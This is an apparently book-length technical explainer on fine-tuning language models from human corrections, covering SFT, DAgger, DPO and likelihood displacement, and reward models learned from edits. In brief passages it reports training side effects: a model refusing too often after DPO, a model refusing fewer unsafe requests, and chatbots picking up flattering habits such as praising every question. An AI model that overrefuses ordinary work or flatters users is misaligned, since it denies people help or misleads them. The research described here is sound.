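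So 8% of the tokens supply 71% of the loss, and SFT emphasizes the annotator's changes without anyone marking them. The 71% somewhat overstates this emphasis, because training follows the slope of the loss, not its size. The model converts a raw score for each token into a probability, and the push on that score is one minus the probability, which is 0.1 for each kept token and 0.95 for each changed one. By this measure the changed tokens supply 7.6 of 16.8, or 45%. The rest of the push raises the probability of words the model would have written anyway, which is harmless as long as those words are right.

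### Edits and fresh answers

If the annotator had written 100 tokens from scratch, the model might have given them a typical probability of 0.3 each, making the loss 120 instead of 34. Most of the difference would come from the annotator's own phrasing rather than from facts, and the model has to learn that phrasing along with the content.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested something close to this, with GPT-4 instead of people correcting the answers. They collected answers from two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, and had GPT-4 fix the mistakes with as few changes as possible. They then compared training on these corrected answers with training on solutions that people had written and on answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch. Mistral's accuracy after training was as follows.

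| Task | Human solutions | GPT-4's answers | Mistral's answers, minimally corrected | Llama's answers, minimally corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 56.2% | 54.7% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 31.4% | 29.7% |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 42.7% |

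The minimally corrected answers beat the human solutions on every task and roughly matched GPT-4's, although they were shorter. They were also less surprising to the model. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, was 2.47 for Mistral's corrected answers and 3.81 for GPT-4's. (The imaginary correction above has a perplexity of 1.4 and the imaginary demonstration 3.3.)

The human solutions may have done badly for other reasons, since many of them are terse. In a cleaner experiment that kept the content fixed, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more familiar, lower-perplexity wording and 23.1% after training on the less familiar wording.

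The last column of the table shows that training Mistral on Llama's corrected answers worked about as well as training it on its own corrected answers. This suggests that the text need not come from the model being trained. Perhaps any text that sounds like a language model would work, in which case a developer could reuse corrections of an older model's answers.

Training on unfamiliar targets also hurt performance on other tasks. Mistral solved 41.3% of the math word problems before training. It solved only 25.8% after training on human explanations of commonsense questions, but 46.2% after training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. Developers should therefore test the model on subjects that the annotators' corrections didn't cover.

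### Correcting a learner where it goes wrong

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem long before chatbots. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. If the expert is a good driver, the examples all come from the middle of the lane, so the program doesn't learn what to do when it drifts towards the edge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the problem. If the program's chance of a mistake per step is ε in situations the expert would get into, it can make up to *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps, because each mistake may lead it somewhere unfamiliar. With 100 steps and ε at one in a thousand, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. This is the worst case, and many tasks lead to fewer mistakes.

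Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner tries the task itself.
3. For every situation the learner got into, the expert gives the right action.
4. The learner trains on all the data so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

In the worst case, mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to *T*, if the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors. Ross and colleagues tried the method on steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

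For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. A demonstration covers only the situations that the annotator's writing creates. A correction starts from an answer the model gave. In the Webb example, the model wrote "the" after "Webb took", and the correction replaces it with "its". Up to and including the first changed word, a correction therefore provides what the expert provides in DAgger, which is the right next step in a situation the learner itself reached.

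After that word, training on the corrected answer is less like DAgger. The annotator has removed the mistake, so the model never learns how to continue once it has written "the very first pictures". DAgger's expert would have labeled that situation too, perhaps with "or rather its first, because a telescope in Chile got there in 2004". For short answers this omission matters little, since few users want a chatbot that constantly interrupts itself.

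Masking matters more for agents, which are models that take many actions in a row, such as searching files and editing code. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had a weaker model start repairing a software bug, then switched to a stronger one at a random turn among the first 30. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs in which the repaired program passed its tests. The weaker model's turns stayed in the text with a mask of 0, so the model being trained learned to produce only the stronger model's turns.

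On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this did 13–14% better in relative terms than training on complete runs by the stronger model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, collected the stronger model's preferred action at every turn and beat the best alternative by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points. Both experiments trained fairly small models and used another model as the expert. A human expert would have to read the whole run before taking over.

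Human correction would be cheaper if people were shown only the places where a run went wrong. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, describes a filter that would suit this. A preliminary model identifies the decisions where failed runs tend to go wrong, and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data includes corrected actions for such points.

Lauffer and colleagues also found that training on the weaker model's own successful runs could make it considerably worse. This is a reason to try setting the mask to 0 for the kept words of a corrected answer as well. Chat answers differ enough from bug repairs that a developer should compare training with and without this change before adopting it.

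DAgger also depends on repeated rounds of correction, because after training the model makes new mistakes that the old corrections don't cover. An exercise like Google's in February 2023 is a single round unless employees also correct the retrained chatbot.

### How many targets developers have used

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on only 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. They took most of the answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves. People rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons and Bard's in 58%.

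"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and afterwards only learns which style and format to use. In the paper's tests with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts helped, while more examples of the same kind did not. If the hypothesis is right, a thousand corrections can teach a chatbot to explain astronomy to a nine-year-old only if it already learned the astronomy in pretraining.

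The hypothesis is too strong, at least for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 examples from a single task, such as school math. Models trained on the task-specific examples gave far more correct answers on that task. Yet GPT-4o preferred the math answers from the model trained on LIMA's examples, even though many were wrong. LIMA's good results also came from people and models choosing the answer they preferred, so those results may partly reflect the same preference for polish.

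Meta used more examples for Llama 2. It set aside millions of examples from other sources and got better results from a much smaller set of prompts and answers written by vendors' annotators. It stopped at 27,540 examples. Touvron and colleagues had compared 180 of the human answers with the model's own and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. Meta put its further effort into comparisons and collected over 1.4 million.

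Meta's annotators wrote demonstrations. Paying for another complete answer is wasteful on prompts where the model already matches the annotators, but the prompts where it doesn't are good candidates for correction. At the illustrative $31.58 per usable correction by an employee, a dataset the size of LIMA's would cost about $32,000 and one the size of Llama 2's about $870,000. It seems wise to start with a thousand corrections and measure their effect, especially since Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

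Loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity on held-out text didn't track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they chose the final version by hand, using its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

### Rewriting a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers now rely less on human-written answers as targets for training them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using automatic checks of math answers and code as the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that human solutions can hold a model back because they often leave out steps such as reflecting and checking.

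R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek asked annotators to rewrite some of this reasoning in a natural, conversational style. It then gave these rewrites to a language model as examples to follow in rewriting more reasoning, and people checked the results. DeepSeek used thousands of these texts as SFT targets before the main reinforcement learning.

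| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1, after SFT on the rewritten reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 30.1 |

Dev1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at math. DeepSeek attributes the weaker math to the small number of examples. Dev1 had also not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero good at math, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting. Further rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning restored the math and factual scores.

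DeepSeek kept human-made targets for tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable automatic reward. For math and code it relied mainly on the model's own answers, filtered for correctness. A developer with a limited budget for corrections could reasonably spend most of it on tasks that lack such a reward.

When an annotator corrects a reasoning model's final answer but not its reasoning, the two can contradict each other in the training target. For example, the reasoning may still conclude that Webb took the first exoplanet picture, while the corrected answer says otherwise. Setting the mask to 0 for the reasoning doesn't help much, because the model still learns to give the corrected answer after the faulty reasoning. It is better to have the model write new reasoning that leads to the corrected answer, and to have someone read it.

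### Facts the model doesn't know

Training on accurate corrections can teach a model to make up facts. Suppose a corrected answer gives 2004 as the year a telescope first photographed an exoplanet, and the model had not already learned this date. SFT makes "2004" more probable in that position. After hundreds of similar corrections, the easiest pattern for the model to learn is that good answers about telescopes contain exact years. It may then give an exact year for a discovery it has learned nothing about.

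*Actionable Feedback* (2026) corrected language models' summaries of hospital stays with simulated edits based on clinicians' notes. After SFT on the edited summaries, the models wrote summaries that were more like the clinicians' but less supported by the patient records. This is probably because clinicians draw on information from outside those records. If a doctor adds something the patient mentioned at the bedside, a model that sees only the records can imitate the addition only by making something up. SFT on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch had the same drawback.

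To catch such facts, a developer can ask the model the question ten or twenty times before training. If "2004" never comes up, the developer should either add the annotator's source to the prompt, so that the model learns to take the year from a text, or remove the year from the target. After training, the warning sign is that the model gives more names and dates but is no more accurate on questions with known answers.

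SFT may also be a weak remedy for false statements in general. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, on corrections of its own false claims. This raised the rate at which it fixed such claims by only about 2–4%, a gain that reinforcement learning easily achieved. A second attempt added examples of the model retracting claims. It beat the original model by 8 percentage points in one setting but trailed reinforcement learning by more than 15. The paper evaluated only one training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

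### Mistakes and habits that spread

SFT makes mistakes that survive correction, like "Caboano", more probable. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 often fixed one error in a solution but missed another, so the result was still wrong. When a mistake becomes more frequent after training, someone should search the accepted corrections for it.

The loss also gives a careless annotator's correction the same weight as a careful one's. *REALM* (2026) proposes recording who supplied each target and estimating each annotator's expertise during training, so that unreliable targets have less influence. Even without such a method, storing the annotator's identity with every correction is worthwhile because a developer can then remove one person's work and retrain.

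A model trained on corrected answers picks up their style more easily than their facts. Developers sometimes choose that style on purpose. Zhou and colleagues wrote their 200 answers in a uniform tone because early experiments showed that it helped. DeepSeek wanted R1 to reason in the first person because users find that more engaging, but acknowledged that it may also lead them to trust the model more than they should. Unintended habits are a problem because the model learns them too. If one annotator writes many of the corrections and opens each by praising the question, the chatbot will soon praise everyone's questions.

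Corrections can remove such habits too. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction by three language models. The writers found the same faults in all three models' work, including clichés and needless explanation. Expert judges mostly preferred the edited paragraphs to the originals. In a paragraph about regular dinners with a father, one writer cut a description of clinking chopsticks and explained that the dinners began after the mother's death. This improved the paragraph, but a model trained on many similar edits might habitually add bereavements to its stories.

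Models don't always learn to over-edit from over-edited answers, though. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators clarified citizens' contributions to a public consultation, usually by editing a language model's draft. Small models trained on the results rephrased the contributions less than the annotators had. An AI judge preferred the small models' versions in 194 of 348 cases and the annotators' in 111, with 43 draws. Perhaps the annotators' unnecessary changes were too varied for the models to learn.

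A simple way to check whether habits are spreading is to collect a few hundred answers to unrelated questions before and after training and count the most common openings and phrases in each set.

### The answer that SFT ignores

SFT lowers the probability of the rejected word only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to one. If training raises the probability of "its" after "Webb took" from 0.3 to 0.6, the total for all other words falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If they all shrink in proportion, the rejected word "the" falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and an acceptable word such as "photographs" shrinks by the same factor.

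The model can also repeat the false claim in other words. After training on the corrected sentence, it might still write that Webb "became the first telescope to photograph an exoplanet", since SFT has barely changed the probability of that phrasing. To check, a developer can take a sample of prompts whose answers were corrected, generate 50 new answers to each, and count how many repeat the original mistake in any form. If the answers read better but still repeat the mistake, the developer needs a method that also trains on the rejected answer.

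## Training on the answers before and after correction

Reward models and DPO both learn from the rejected answer as well as the preferred one. A correction supplies both, even though no annotator has compared the two versions as a separate task.

### A pair that comes with its own label

Most preference pairs consist of answers that a model generated separately. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which the model gives four answers to each prompt, another model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair.

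Two separate answers to the same question can differ in many ways at once. One telescope answer might stick to galaxies, use short sentences and end with a question for the child, while another repeats the false claim about the first picture and has none of these features. An annotator who prefers the galaxy answer labels it as a whole, so training may reward the closing question by mistake. This is less likely with a corrected pair, because most of the text is the same on both sides. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and reports better results from light revisions than from pairs of separate answers, though the revisions were made by GPT-4 Turbo instead of people.

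The label may also be more reliable. Berger, Exel and colleagues point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) that people have trouble ranking two plausible translations, whereas an editor writes the new version to improve on the old one. This assumes the editor succeeds. Wu and colleagues had other people judge web pages that designers had corrected, and these judges agreed with the designer only 76% of the time. It is worth showing a colleague a sample of pairs, in random order and without saying which version is the correction, and dropping those where the colleague prefers the original.

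When Meta trained Llama 3, a family of open models from 2024, it added corrections to an ordinary comparison task. Annotators saw answers from two models, chose the better answer, and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. They could then improve the chosen answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. This gave some prompts three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings.

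The arrangement makes efficient use of the annotator's time, since a ranking of three answers gives three pairs and the annotator has already read everything before editing. It also addresses Lambert's complaint that the preferred answer is often just the less bad of the two. If both telescope answers contain the false claim, the annotator can choose the better one and then remove the claim from it.

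An answer that the annotator leaves unchanged yields no preference pair, because the two versions are identical and training can't make one more likely than the other. It can still be used as an SFT target.

### What DPO rewards

With the corrected answer as the winner *y*_w and the original as the loser *y*_l, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

Here ρ_w and ρ_l are the log-ratios of the two answers. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the starting model. A log-ratio of +2 means the answer has become about 7.4 times as probable, and −1 means it has fallen to 37% of its starting probability. Both log-ratios are 0 before training. With β = 0.1, the loss in three situations is as follows.

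| Situation | Log-ratio of the corrected answer | Log-ratio of the original | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Correction up, original down | +2 | −1 | 3 | 0.554 |
| Both down | −3 | −8 | 5 | 0.474 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the corrected answer has dropped to a twentieth of its former probability. The original answer has dropped further, to about a three-thousandth, and the formula measures only the gap between the two, which has widened. A model in this state rarely makes the old mistake, but it also rarely gives the corrected answer.

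In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers become less probable on average during training even though the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on test prompts, which were not in the training data.

### Where the probability goes

Any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers. This can be harmless, as when the corrected telescope sentence loses probability to another true sentence about the same planet. But the probability can also go to an answer worse than the original one.

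The reason is how a model scores the next token. It condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Every possible token has its own list, and the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's raw score. Suppose the lists have only two entries, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how mild. The list for the text so far is (−1, 2), and a developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never".

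| Word | Affirmative | Mild | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 0 | 5% |
| Never | −3 | −1 | 1 | 24% | −3 | 0.2% |
| Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9% | 3 | 95% |

Training moves the text's list in the direction from "Never" to "No", which on this made-up scale is one step more affirmative and one step milder. The new list is (0, 3). The gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 1 to 3, as intended in DPO, but "Yes" now has nearly all the probability. This happens because "Never" is a more extreme "No", so moving the list in the direction from "Never" to "No" also moves it towards "Yes".

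Razin and colleagues got this result with real models, which they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" also made "Yes" less probable, but the probability mostly moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". The harmful shift, toward an answer with the opposite meaning, occurred when the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing.

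The result was worse in a larger experiment, in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They trained it on pairs of its own answers, and in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, one slightly better than the other. After training, the model refused 33.4% of unsafe requests, down from 74.4%.

### Why small corrections are risky

A small edit produces two answers that are nearly the same to the model, even when the difference matters a great deal to the reader. If the false claim is in the last of the three telescope points, the two versions are identical up to "the very first". *TAB-PO* (2026) shows that DPO's upward and downward pushes on these shared tokens cancel exactly, so nothing in the loss protects the two good galaxy points.

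The words after the edit are mostly the same in both answers, but they follow slightly different text. DPO trains the model to make "pictures of a planet" more probable after "its first" and less probable after "the very first". The hidden embeddings in the two places are almost the same, so the two updates oppose each other, and their net effect may have little to do with the correction.

Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure of risk, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

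$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

*H*_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred answer, *H*_l is the same sum for the rejected one, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means more displacement. Two almost identical answers have almost the same sum, so their score is close to zero, while answers that the model represents very differently tend to score far below zero.

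In tests on two public datasets, training on the highest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers much less probable, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more probable. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these shifts. I would not conclude from this that small edits are harmless in human corrections, because those datasets consist of separately generated answers, and even the most similar of them probably differ by much more than one phrase. CH-Wang and colleagues used pairs that differed by single passages, and plain DPO failed on some of them.

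High scores were also common when the rejected answer was longer than the preferred one. Corrections that only delete text always produce such pairs, so developers whose editors mostly cut have particular reason to watch for high scores.

A more visible symptom is that the model keeps repeating itself. *TD-DPO* (2026) reported that models trained with DPO on counseling dialogues were more prone to repetitive loops, and that DPO made unnecessarily large changes to the probabilities of words that appeared in both answers. Meta saw repetition at the end of answers when it trained Llama 3. It suspected that the markers that begin and end every answer were the cause, because they appear in both versions and DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time, so it left them out of the loss.

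### Keeping the corrected answer probable

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the corrected answer, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the example above, the SFT loss falls by 2 if the corrected answer's log-ratio is +2 and rises by 3 if it is −3. With λ = 0.2, the weight Meta used for Llama 3, the total loss changes from 0.554 to 0.154 in the first case and from 0.474 to 1.074 in the second. These totals leave out the starting SFT loss, which is the same in both cases. The second case, in which both answers become less probable, now has a higher total loss than no training at all.

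This depends on whether the program sums the SFT loss over the tokens of an answer or averages it, as many do. With averaging, the changes of 2 and 3 for a 100-token answer shrink to 0.02 and 0.03, the totals become 0.550 and 0.480, and training again favors the unwanted result. A weight copied from another project may therefore have no effect.

Anchored losses change the preference part itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose several, including

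$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

where each r̂ is β times an answer's log-ratio. DPO pushes the corrected answer up and the original down with equal force, however far they have already moved. Here each push is strongest when the answer's r̂ is 0 and fades as it moves away. At log-ratios of −3 and −8, the upward push on the corrected answer is 0.244 and the downward push on the original is 0.214, so the training begins to leave the original alone.

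D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that anchored losses consistently beat DPO, but these losses don't rule out displacement. By this formula, the pair at +2 and −1 has a loss of −0.075 and the pair at −3 and −8 has a loss of −0.116, so the unwanted result still has the lower loss. Another version, APO-down, is designed to lower the probability of both answers. It is meant for models whose own answers are already better than the preferred answers in the data, which could happen if a developer reused corrections of a much older model.

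Filtering worked best in Razin's refusal experiment. Adding an SFT loss prevented the fall in refusals, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Discarding the other 95% is affordable when a model generates the pairs. If people wrote the corrections at the illustrative $31.58 each, it would raise the cost to about $630 per pair kept, though the discarded corrections could still be used as SFT targets.

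Some data pipelines also remove near-duplicates by their wording. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) drops pairs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, meaning almost all the words match in the same order. Changing "the very first" to "its first" in a 100-word answer leaves a score of about 0.98. A developer who reuses such a filter without checking what it removes will discard the most precise corrections, which change only a few words, and keep the extensive rewrites.

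Training on pairs of very different answers can also cause problems. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing a model's unsafe answers with refusals written by people. The model assigned low probability to the human wording, and after DPO it refused too often and lost other skills. These side effects disappeared when the developers had the model write the refusals itself. Ren and colleagues' results on unfamiliar wording suggest that full rewrites by annotators could cause the same problems.

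Whichever remedy they use, developers should set aside a few hundred corrected answers and track their average log-probability during training. If it falls steadily while the DPO loss improves, the model is becoming less likely to produce the corrected answers as well as the mistaken ones. Training doesn't always need to stop then, because the probability may be shifting to equally good answers, but someone should read a sample of the model's outputs to check.

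### SFT first, then the pairs

Berger and colleagues tested how SFT and preference training work together on real human corrections. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 corrected translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. The uncorrected translations came from other systems, so the pairs didn't show Tower-Base's own mistakes.

For preference training they chose IPO, a method related to DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of widening it indefinitely. The loss is the squared difference between the gap and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 have a gap of exactly 5 even though both are negative, so IPO is just as open to displacement as DPO.

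The quality scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a model that estimates translation quality on a scale up to 100. The other columns give the share of edited test translations for which the trained model assigned a higher probability to the corrected version than to the uncorrected one.

| Training | German quality | Russian quality | Correction more probable, German | Correction more probable, Russian |
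|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 | 58% | 59% |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 | 62% | 57% |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 | 68% | 62% |
| SFT and IPO losses combined | 97.51 | 93.73 | 68% | 62% |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 | 70% | 63% |
| SFT, then the combined loss | 97.57 | 94.76 | 69% | 68% |

SFT followed by preference training gave the best results in both languages. The Russian results show why the order matters. Before training, Tower-Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the sentence it was supposed to translate. Without SFT first, IPO widened the gap in probability between the corrected and uncorrected translations, but both were so improbable that this did little to make the model produce either. SFT taught the model to translate, and IPO could then make it less likely to produce the uncorrected versions.

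SFT alone also made the uncorrected translations more probable, although the model was not trained on them. For Russian, their probability rose more than that of the corrected ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that the two versions are so close together in the model's hidden embeddings that making one more probable does the same for the other. IPO alone made both versions of the German translations less probable.

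No person judged the new translations. Several trained models scored higher than the human corrections (97.01 for German), which probably reflects the scoring model more than the quality of the editors' work. Even after the best training, the model assigned a higher probability to the uncorrected version in about three cases out of ten.

### One edit as target, preference and cost

People who use a writing assistant correct its drafts without pay, because they need the email or the summary. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies what a developer can learn from these edits. Each edit supplies a target answer for SFT and a preference pair for DPO. A developer could also train a model to predict the edit distance between the draft and the final version, and use the prediction as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

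Edit distance measures the size of a correction, not its importance. Changing "the very first" to "its first" takes two edits and removes a false claim, while rewriting an already correct point about galaxies for a nine-year-old might take thirty. An error that nobody notices adds nothing to the distance because it is left uncorrected.

The theory rests on what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

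$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The left side compares how often users would change answer *y* into *y*′ with how often they would change *y*′ into *y*. The right side compares the two answers' probabilities under π*, an ideal model whose answers need little editing and which stays close to the starting model. If the ideal model gives one answer four times as often as another, users should change the second into the first four times as often as the reverse. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has at least some chance γ of turning any draft into the best possible answer in a single edit.

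The balance equation implies that pairs made by editing follow the same formula for human preferences that underlies reward models and DPO. This matters because the usual justification of DPO assumes that the two answers were generated independently, but an edited answer depends on the draft.

Real editors don't always behave this way. NVIDIA's editors cut weak passages because cutting is easier than writing. Such editors will often shorten a long answer but seldom lengthen a short one, even when the long one is better, so using the equation would mean mistaking their convenience for a preference.

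Misra and colleagues prove a theorem for each use of the edits. With SFT, the gap between the trained model and the ideal one shrinks as the number of edits grows, but only to a floor that depends on how far the starting model is from the ideal and how often users stop short of the best answer. The floor is low if users reach the best answer 90% of the time, but if they usually fix one thing and leave the rest, more data of the same kind won't lower it, because the model is imitating partly corrected answers.

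DPO has no such floor, because a half-finished correction is still better than the draft. The number of edits it needs depends on coverage, which is how well the collected pairs represent the answers a trained model might give. Reinforcement learning on the cost needs less data when the cost is simple to predict and the starting model already gives good answers fairly often. In all three cases, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many edits.

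SFT can get below its floor through repeated rounds of editing and retraining. Under these assumptions, each round multiplies the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones by at most 1 − γ. If γ is 0.2, a distance of 0.5 falls to at most 0.4 after one round and about 0.05 after ten, ignoring errors from limited data. Like DAgger, this method requires users to correct the retrained model's answers in each round.

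The experiments used tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An assistant summarizes articles or writes emails for a user with unstated preferences, such as a professional greeting and closing, which vary with the type of source text. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and made the edits, so no people took part. Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The simulated users were either thorough, enforcing all their preferences every time, or partial, enforcing a random selection.

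The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for a thorough user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's answer. Lower is better, and 0.21 means about 42 changed tokens in a 200-token answer.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
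| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined DPO and SFT loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT helped a great deal when edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as its theorem predicts. The evidence that DPO works better than SFT with partial edits is weaker. For summaries, the SFT result of 0.93 varied by 0.19 between runs, and when a different language model played the user at test time, SFT scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78. For emails, DPO still scored clearly higher than SFT.

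When the edits were thorough, DPO made summaries worse than no training did. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off the repetitions before scoring. Displacement could explain both problems, and the large gain from adding the SFT loss fits that explanation. However, the researchers didn't measure whether the edited answers had become less probable. The combined model also tended to repeat itself.

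For emails with partial edits, the combined loss did no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect that they picked a poor value for λ, because they chose it by how well the model predicted held-out edits. The last row of the table gives results for a program that chooses among the three trained models. It tries all three on real requests, keeps a running average of how much users edit each model's answers, and increasingly picks the model with the lowest average. This method was not the best in any of the four columns, but it was always close to the best. A company with many users could easily do the same.

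The untrained model's score of 0.95 on summaries means that a thorough user changed nearly as many tokens as the answer contained, so these edits were effectively full rewrites. The results therefore provide little evidence about corrections of a single phrase, where the risk of displacement is probably greatest. Misra and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning on the cost because they considered it too hard to implement, so one of the three theorems has no experimental support.

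Gao and colleagues had used such edits without training the model. Their method had a language model infer the user's preferences from each edit, then added them to the prompt the next time a similar text came up. For learning one user's habits, this takes less computation than training, and the user can read and correct the inferred preferences.

### Scores learned from edits

An edit shows which words were at fault, so a reward model can in principle learn to score single tokens instead of whole answers. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried this on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. They took the worse answer from each pair in an existing dataset, had it lightly edited, and trained a reward model that scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens. The scores of words that appear in both versions roughly cancel, so training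 concentrates on the words that changed.

The model trained this way beat a reference model 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary RLHF. Training on the same data with a reward model that scored whole answers gave 51.2%, and the 0.4-point difference is well within the margin of error, so nearly all the gain came from the edited pairs. Claude 2 made all the edits and Claude also judged the results, so the gain may partly reflect Claude's preferences.

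In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a small reward model on 1,000 of 1,282 pairs, each containing an AI-written paragraph and a professional writer's corrected version. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10. The model learned both to pick the better paragraph of a pair and to predict the scores.

On a benchmark built from five datasets of writing judgments, the reward model picked the better text 74.3% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o managed 40.9%, which is worse than guessing, mainly because it preferred AI writing to human writing. The average hides large differences between datasets:

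| Texts compared | Reward model | Pangram (a detector of AI text) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-judged texts, human against AI (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Unused paragraphs from the writers' edits | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts (Style Mimic) | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Two AI texts, judged by ordinary users (LM Arena) | 51.0% | 48.4% |

Since every training pair ranks a human-edited text above an AI-written one, a reward model could do well by recognizing AI writing, as the detector did when it got a perfect score on one dataset. But the reward model also beat chance on pairs of human texts, where the detector didn't help, so it must have learned something about quality. On LM Arena, it did about as well as chance. Professional writers and ordinary users may want different things, or the users' judgments may be too noisy to predict.

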